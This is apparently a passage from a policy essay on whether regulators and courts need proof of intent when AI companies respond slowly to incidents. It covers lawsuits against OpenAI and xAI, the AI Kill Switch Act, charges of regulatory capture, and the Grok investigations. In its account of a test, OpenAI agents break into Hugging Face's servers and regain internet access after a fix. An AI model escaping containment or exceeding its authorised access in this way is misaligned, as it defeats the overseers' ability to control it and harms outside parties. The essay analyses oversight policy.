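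The case may also end before the court reaches that question, because LASST has to show that the break-in injured it. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

**Florida v. OpenAI.** Florida's case is about ChatGPT, not the break-in. In one paragraph of its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI both of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and of acting "despite knowing the danger". It uses the phrase "reckless and willful conduct" only for Sam Altman, whom it wants to hold personally liable.

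According to PPC Land (2026), the ten claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, which require very different states of mind. Florida is also seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Its consumer protection law allows these only for "willful" violations, but counts a violation as willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In ordinary speech, a company that should have known but didn't is merely careless. A future headline saying that OpenAI "willfully" broke Florida law might therefore mean only that the company was negligent.

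OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and Florida asked the judge to send it back. She had not ruled by 21 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reported.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that these states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. As evidence, the eight complaints should count as roughly one accusation.

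**Raine v. OpenAI.** Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint in October. The family's lawyers told Ostrovsky (2025) that the amendment changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct (*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*).

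The new evidence came from OpenAI's published rules for its models. In 2022, the company told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, it told the chatbot not to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content. It kept an instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm throughout the later changes. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, called relaxing the rules an "intentional decision" to put engagement first.

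OpenAI certainly meant to change these rules, but its reason is much less clear. The family says OpenAI wanted more engagement, but it may have wanted to avoid making people in distress feel rejected, which many people believe can happen when a chatbot ends the conversation. Internal messages about the change would help show which reason mattered to OpenAI.

The lawyers' public description is also stronger than most of their legal argument. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* bases the charge of malice on "conscious disregard for the safety of minor users", the part of the punitive damages rule that resembles recklessness. Ostrovsky likewise writes that the lawyers will have to prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. The lawyers also claim negligence and strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was.

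One part of the complaint does depend on a more serious state of mind. The lawyers cite a California law against "deliberately" helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. But the acts they list under it are things ChatGPT wrote, so the lawyers would still need to connect those acts to a person's intention.

OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing partly that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among the lawsuits that California's courts are now handling together in San Francisco. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This organisational step has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

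What OpenAI knew is also in dispute in two lawsuits over shootings. A woman is suing the company in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Bot Mutiny reports, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented it. The same defence would be harder to use in that case because OpenAI's staff had discussed the shooter's account. OpenAI would have to argue that its staff knew about the conversations but could not have known what would follow.

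In her lawsuit against xAI, Ashley St. Clair alleges negligence and also claims that Grok is a defective product. Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design* that, for the defect claim, St. Clair would have to show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. She would not need evidence of what anyone at xAI wanted, so she could win even if the whole delay resulted from honest confusion.

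St. Clair also makes the far more serious accusation that, after she complained, xAI "retaliated" by cutting off her income from X and generating many more sexualised images of her. Users could have requested the extra images without xAI's involvement, but somebody at the company presumably decided to stop paying her, or wrote the rule that did so. Records of that decision might show the motive.

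xAI responded by moving her case from a New York state court to federal court and suing her in Texas for breaking X's user agreement. The first class action over the images makes similar product claims. The judge's refusals to pause it or move it to Texas did not concern whether those claims were true. Virginia and Oregon sued only in late November.

### When a company refuses to hand over records

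California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued seven weeks later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that by then it had received some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be true if the two sides were still disputing how much OpenAI had to provide.

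OpenAI's resistance to broad demands is weak evidence that it is hiding proof of guilt. Lawyers for innocent companies also resist such demands, because anything they hand over may end up in the next lawsuit. If, to use invented figures, 80 percent of companies with something to hide would resist and 60 percent of those without would too, a refusal would raise a 10 percent probability that a company is hiding something to only about 13 percent.

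Courts draw stronger conclusions as a company's behaviour gets worse. In California, a jury may not draw any conclusion from a valid claim that records are privileged, such as a lawyer's confidential advice. It may hold wilful suppression of evidence against a company. If a company disobeys a judge's order to produce records, the judge can eventually treat the disputed facts as proved. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that permanently lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to keep them from the other side and was not merely careless.

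It may be fair to infer that the missing records are unfavourable, but that doesn't establish what they contain. OpenAI's messages from 27 June might show that somebody let the test continue to protect a launch date, or that a tired engineer misread the alert. A misreading would be embarrassing and expensive, but not deliberate.

If OpenAI withheld records in October, when it was facing several lawsuits, that is evidence of what its managers and lawyers wanted at that time. A company that was unintentionally slow in June could have good reason to hide its slowness by October.

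What a company withholds may be more revealing than the fact that it withholds something. California says it received communications with outsiders, which could hardly show who inside OpenAI understood the alert. The state could ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the incident tickets and internal messages from late May to 8 July. If OpenAI then handed over everything except the messages about letting the test continue, and could not explain the gap, that would be much better evidence against it than its resistance so far.

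## How claims about motive affect regulation

Regulators usually have to respond to an incident long before they see the messages that would show what the company intended. Until then, they work from a guess about what kind of company it is. Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three such guesses in a 1984 chapter on why American businesses break regulations. They had interviewed inspectors of factories, nursing homes, dairies, trucks and oil refineries, mostly in California, and managers at some of the companies those inspectors visited.

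| How the regulator sees the company | Why it broke the rule | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Breaking the rule paid | Deters it, with frequent inspections and heavy penalties |
| Principled but in disagreement | It thinks the rule is unreasonable | Persuades it, and changes the rule if the objection is sound |
| Incompetent | Nobody was managing the matter properly | Advises and supervises it |

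A company that delays deliberately belongs in the first row, as do most companies that knowingly make a trade-off. One that didn't know about a problem or couldn't fix it faster belongs in the third. The second row covers a company that leaves something alone because it doesn't consider it a fault. Elon Musk's open defence of a permissive Grok partly fits this row.

Kagan and Scholz argued that each response backfires when the company broke the rule for a different reason. Advice gives a calculating company more time, while a large fine may teach a muddled company to call its lawyers before its engineers. They admitted that their interviews were not a representative sample. But one of their observations is hard to square with the idea that all companies simply calculate. Three large oil refineries in the same Californian county, which inspectors visited almost every day, had sharply different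 violation rates. (The refineries may also have differed in how much it cost them to comply.)

Regulators can avoid some of the guessing about motive by reacting to what a company does. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, examined how regulators' and companies' strategies affect each other over time and favoured a version of tit for tat. The regulator starts out cooperative, gets tough if the company evades the rules, and relents when it complies again. To do this, the regulator must be able to tell whether the company is complying, which is difficult when an incident happens inside an AI developer's own network.

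### The kill switch bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to make AI developers keep a working off switch. The law professor Kate Klonick thought Congress was reacting to OpenAI's flattering picture of itself.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, complains that OpenAI described a failure of control as proof of its models' power, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She does not claim that OpenAI staged the break-in. Even the remedy resembled a sale, since OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models for defence. Klonick connects this with what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products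 and so helps to advertise them.

According to Klonick, a lawmaker who sees an overpowering machine will want a way to turn it off, while one who sees an ordinary company cutting corners will want mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how developers contain their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. She worried that the first choice would be hard to undo, like Europe's cookie notices, which survive although they achieve little.

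The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is less one-sided than its name. Its main terms are:

- It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.
- Companies must be able to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely.
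- They must report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
- After such an incident, the department can order anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the automatic record of its activity), and the department checks that it has obeyed.
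- The department can demand documents and testimony.
- Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department must take account of the company's culpability, its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

Lieu and Moran's bill already includes reporting and a limited kind of audit. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI explained it, so OpenAI's framing can't have produced the bill, though it may have helped win support for it. When Lieu introduced the bill, his office said that an OpenAI model "recently went rogue" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

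Congress has not clearly turned away from the measures Klonick prefers, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu is also writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Showing that OpenAI's framing changed the outcome would require finding a lawmaker who had planned to support audits but backed a kill switch instead after reading the announcement.

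Klonick's argument about what the bill would miss is stronger. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have covered it. A regulator could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside someone else's servers. The bill is also about systems that companies offer to others, and the main model was an unreleased prototype. This objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because it was a commercial product.

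An off switch would also have done little to shorten the delay in July, because nearly all of it came before the incident was detected. The bill's reporting deadline wouldn't have sped up detection either, since it starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident.

### Why others saw a real warning

Supporters of the bill can make their case without relying on OpenAI's version of events. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out in the statement from Lieu's office that no law guarantees that a developer can turn off a malfunctioning system. This is true whether the system is highly capable or badly installed. Factories put emergency stop buttons even on simple machines because operators make mistakes.

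Klonick also considers the switch partly redundant, because in June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Lieu's office draws the opposite conclusion, calling that an awkward use of an export law. Under the bill, a company could at least ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, although it would have to obey in the meantime.

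Casey Newton argued in Platformer that the Hugging Face attack showed both that developers are responsible for what their models do and that they do not fully control the most advanced ones. He rejected the choice between a powerful model and a careless company as explanations for the attack. He also doubted that any publicity could outweigh the damage of being known for a model that attacks other companies.

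The reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, a month after both essays, support Newton on this point. The June alert and the missing monitors support Klonick's claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". But agents also got back onto the internet after OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about, and a company's carelessness is more dangerous when its agents can do this.

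The measures Klonick lists are still good even if she is wrong about the models. Reporting, audits and liability would be useful against a company that was calculating, careless or overwhelmed, so lawmakers can pass them without first deciding which of these OpenAI was.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency meant to regulate it. In the AI debate, critics often use the term to accuse a company of exaggerating a danger to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

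Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation the next month. Anthropic had reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the attack. When a US senator called for urgent regulation, LeCun told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

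Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks in a public statement. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which it had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. (In fact, smaller developers of frontier models still have some duties under that law, but the heavier ones fall on the large companies.)

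The revenue threshold in SB 53 is a good answer to the claim that the law was meant to hurt start-ups. It doesn't address the claim that the law was meant to hurt Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, so the law required little new work from it, while a competitor that had spent less on safety would have to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to LeCun's version. According to Platformer, Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models, and in July 2026 it did not sign an industry letter defending them. Amodei wrote that the company was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would help its business. But someone sincerely afraid of misuse might want the same restrictions, because a developer can't recall a model once people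 have downloaded it. OpenAI signed the letter, though it had reportedly also lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

The accusers had interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist and served an administration that opposed state AI laws, while LeCun worked for a company that had built much of its AI strategy on open models. Those interests are a reason to check their accusations, just as Anthropic's interests are a reason to check its warnings.

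Most of the public evidence fits both explanations. A company that feared AI would ask for regulation, and so would one that wanted to burden its rivals. Better evidence would have to be much more likely under one explanation than under the other:

- Internal estimates of the risk. If staff privately considered a danger small while the company called it grave in public, the charge of fear-mongering would be close to proved.
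- Lobbying memos. A document that ranked bills by what they would cost competitors would count heavily against Anthropic, and one that ranked them by how much risk they removed would count in its favour.
- The company's position on a rule that addresses the danger without helping its business, such as a safety test that its own models might fail and open models might pass.
- What the same people said before they had anything to sell. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accident risks from AI in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

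The 2016 paper makes it unlikely that the founders invented their fears for commercial reasons. But many different rules would address those fears, and the paper isn't evidence of how Anthropic chooses among them. Anthropic could sincerely believe in the danger and still favor the rules it would find easiest to follow, as any company has reason to do.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for business. A legislator who discovered the bootleggers' motive would still have to look at how the bans affected drinkers and who profited from them to judge whether they were a good idea.

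The same applies to the warnings. LeCun called the studies dubious, but others can check whether he is right without knowing why Anthropic published them. The Hugging Face break-in has since made the general warning about AI-driven hacking look well founded. Motive matters more when a regulator has to take a company's word for something, such as a risk estimate based on data nobody else can see. If the company may be exaggerating, the natural response is to demand the data rather than reject the warning.

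### What regulators did about Grok

Accusations of bad intent surrounded the Grok images, but the official inquiries have mostly been about something else.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, after X had announced new restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

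Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue. X had to assess the risk of illegal content properly, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, minimise how long it stayed up, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Although the last duty depends on what X knew, none depends on its motive, so Ofcom could find a breach even if confusion over whom to call at xAI caused the whole delay.

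The limits of the law have affected the inquiry more than motive has. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. This was a problem because the separate Grok app had kept generating undressed images of people after X restricted the public account. Later that month Ofcom announced that its own researchers would test X and the version of Grok on X, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. Such tests show what a product does without relying on its maker's description.

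In an update on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and related complaints. It had found that, under certain conditions, unverified accounts could reach pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside its examination of X's duties to protect children without making a finding. This was close to Scholz's cooperative strategy. The approach saves time, but a company that is always treated this way may learn to fix only the problems the regulator notices.

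Nine months after opening its case on the Grok images, Ofcom had not made even a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's inquiry, which also began in January, was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports under the Act and that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have believed that Grok was legally a separate service, or nobody may have thought of it, or somebody may have preferred not to look. Any of these could lead to the same breach of a duty to assess risks. The duty therefore removes much of the reward for wilful blindness, whereas a reporting deadline can increase that reward.

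Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident". She may well be right about the permissive design, but her legal argument doesn't depend on that claim.

The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests what a finding against X might look like. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for assessing the risk badly and doing too little about it, and observes that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission didn't accuse Meta of wanting the scams, although Meta earns money from advertising. Evidence that Meta had long known of the problem was enough for the preliminary finding.

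Europe also banned AI "nudification" tools, with effect from the beginning of December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not put a system on the market for the purpose of making nudified images, or market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. People and organisations may not use an AI system to make these images.

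Two of the three parts refer to purpose, but the second makes it unnecessary to prove what a developer like xAI intended. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that safeguards must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse and "correct observed or reported misuse". This makes a slow response part of the offence. If the ban had applied in January, the question would have been whether it was reasonable to leave the tool open to everyone for eight days after users began reporting the pictures. Answering it would still have required an argument about what was feasible.

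Of the four measures, only the one by French prosecutors depends on a claim about motive. They suspect that somebody stirred up the controversy to raise the companies' value, and they would need evidence of that purpose. Accusations of bad intent may have made regulators and politicians act faster, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of three million sexualised pictures.

### Rules that avoid the question of intent

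Five kinds of rule can shorten or expose a slow response without requiring anyone to establish why it was slow.

| Rule | The case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design duties | They apply before anyone is hurt | Somebody has to decide which safeguards are reasonable |
| Strict liability | The company pays for the harm a defective product does during a delay, whatever caused the delay | Victims have to sue, and many won't |
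| Reporting deadlines | Missing one is easy to prove | Most start only when the company notices |
| Preserved records | A later inquiry can find out who knew what | They contain only what somebody recorded |
| Outside investigators | The facts don't depend on the company's account | The company may limit what they can see |

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues for judging AI models by their foreseeable harmful uses, as regulators judge other products. Removing pictures one at a time leaves in place the tool that makes them. Blocking the tool in certain countries doesn't help much either, because a picture made in one country can reach another within minutes. According to the article, many models have both good and bad uses, but this is a poor defence when the harm is severe and foreseeable and proportionate controls could prevent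 it.

The effect of a design duty depends heavily on what counts as "proportionate". A filter that blocks fake nude images of real people barely restricts honest users. But the voice-cloning company's first filters would have cut off patients who had lost their voices, so a strict design duty might have removed a useful product along with the fraud.

Design duties also help employees who want to fix a problem. Safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when told that the law required a change. X's safety staff had warned management about Grok for months. A legal duty might have made those warnings harder to set aside, even if management's priorities had stayed the same.

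Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective product causes, gives the company a reason to shorten every part of the delay, including the time it takes to notice the harm, because it can't save money by not looking. But the incentive depends on victims suing. A woman whose picture Grok altered may not know about it, and if she does, suing will draw more attention to her. Harm spread thinly over many people can therefore cost the company little. Liability that is too broad, on the other hand, may keep developers from releasing products that do far more good than harm.

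Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to preserve a model's weights and telemetry after an emergency order. These would help explain what the agents did, but not why staff let a test continue. For that, investigators need incident tickets, chat messages and meeting minutes. The department could demand such documents under the bill, but some might no longer exist, because companies often delete messages automatically after a few weeks. A better rule would require companies to keep these records from the first serious alert, before anyone knows whether it will matter.

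The bill would also exempt from freedom of information laws the non-public information that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets and details that could help attackers. But outsiders would still rely on the company's account about as much as they do now, unless the department published its own findings.

**Outside investigators.** METR's inquiry at OpenAI was valuable, but it depended on an invitation and did not cover the company's decisions. In US aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes under its own legal powers, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and pilots therefore risk less by being frank with it. A similar body for AI could investigate why staff let a test run, and it would not have to decide whether anyone owes damages. Victims might object that they couldn't use the most authoritative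 account of an incident in court, though they could still obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

### Why penalties still rise with intent

Intent may still be worth investigating even if these rules work without proof of it, because there are two good reasons to penalize a company more heavily for delaying on purpose.

A company that delays a fix on purpose will usually try to hide it. Suppose it expects to gain $10 million from the delay and thinks it has a 25 percent chance of being caught. A $10 million fine would cost it only $2.5 million on average, so the delay would still pay. The fine would have to reach $40 million to cancel out the expected gain. A company that is slow because it is disorganised hasn't made this calculation, and a fine that large would mostly punish it for being easy to catch.

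The second reason is the effect on other developers. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that about a fifth of people would always obey the rules, one in twenty would try to evade them, and the rest would comply only if the government punished the cheats. These were rough guesses about shopkeepers and landlords, but an AI developer that pays for monitoring and sees a rival skip it without consequences could easily stop monitoring too.

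Heavier penalties for intent may also lead companies to tell employees to write less, because the best proof of a deliberate delay is usually something an employee wrote. That would make the companies' decisions worse as well as harder to investigate, because an engineer who is afraid to describe a danger in an email may not describe it at all.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by raising penalties for acts that usually accompany a deliberate delay, such as lying to a regulator, destroying records or keeping a known defect out of the normal procedure. Volkswagen's false explanations were easier to prove than the reasons behind them. A company is more likely to report itself if it gains nothing by staying silent, and the Kill Switch Act would make self-reporting a factor in setting fines.

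Under the GDPR, carelessness is enough for a fine, and intent can increase it. This seems right for slow responses because victims get a fix without waiting for an argument about motive. That argument takes place later, when there may be documents to support it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who wrongly assumes bad faith may dismiss true information. In 1978 an American appeals court struck down a rule requiring better brakes on trucks, because evidence showed that the new systems were unreliable and might have caused more accidents. According to Kagan and Scholz, the road safety regulator had apparently gone ahead despite this evidence partly because it distrusted what the industry told it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer that asks for another week because its first filter doesn't work.

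False accusations also affect what companies disclose. Most of the evidence against OpenAI over the June alert came from OpenAI's own report. If companies that publish their mistakes are accused of conspiracy while those that keep quiet are not, companies will disclose less in future reports.

Failing to recognize a deliberate strategy can do much more harm. It let Volkswagen sell its diesel cars for about eighteen more months. In an AI misuse incident, such a mistake harms the next victims, who have no say in how much benefit of the doubt the company receives.

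The balance between these errors depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it does. Suppose a regulator can advise the voice-cloning company, order it to block the fraud at once and keep its records, or punish it for deliberate delay. The harm figures below are invented and include harm to both the public and the company.

| Response | Cost if the delay was innocent | Cost if it was deliberate |
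|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0 | 20 |
| Order to fix and keep records | 1 | 4 |
| Punishment | 6 | 0 |

The average cost of each response then depends on how probable it is that the delay was deliberate.

| Probability of deliberate delay | Advice | Order | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

With these figures, the order is the best choice whenever the probability that the delay was deliberate is between about 6 and 56 percent. Most public accusations of deliberate delay probably fall in that range when first made. The order is never the perfect response to either kind of company, but it isn't a disaster for either, and the records it saves may later justify a punishment or clear the company.

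These limits depend on how serious the harm is and how much the order would disrupt. If the harm were reversible and the order meant shutting down a service that hospitals relied on, advice would be the better choice over a wider range. The calculation also assumes that the regulator can issue the order within days. If a provisional finding takes nine months, the company will have fixed the fault or profited from it long before then, and the regulator can only decide on punishment, the decision for which intent matters most.
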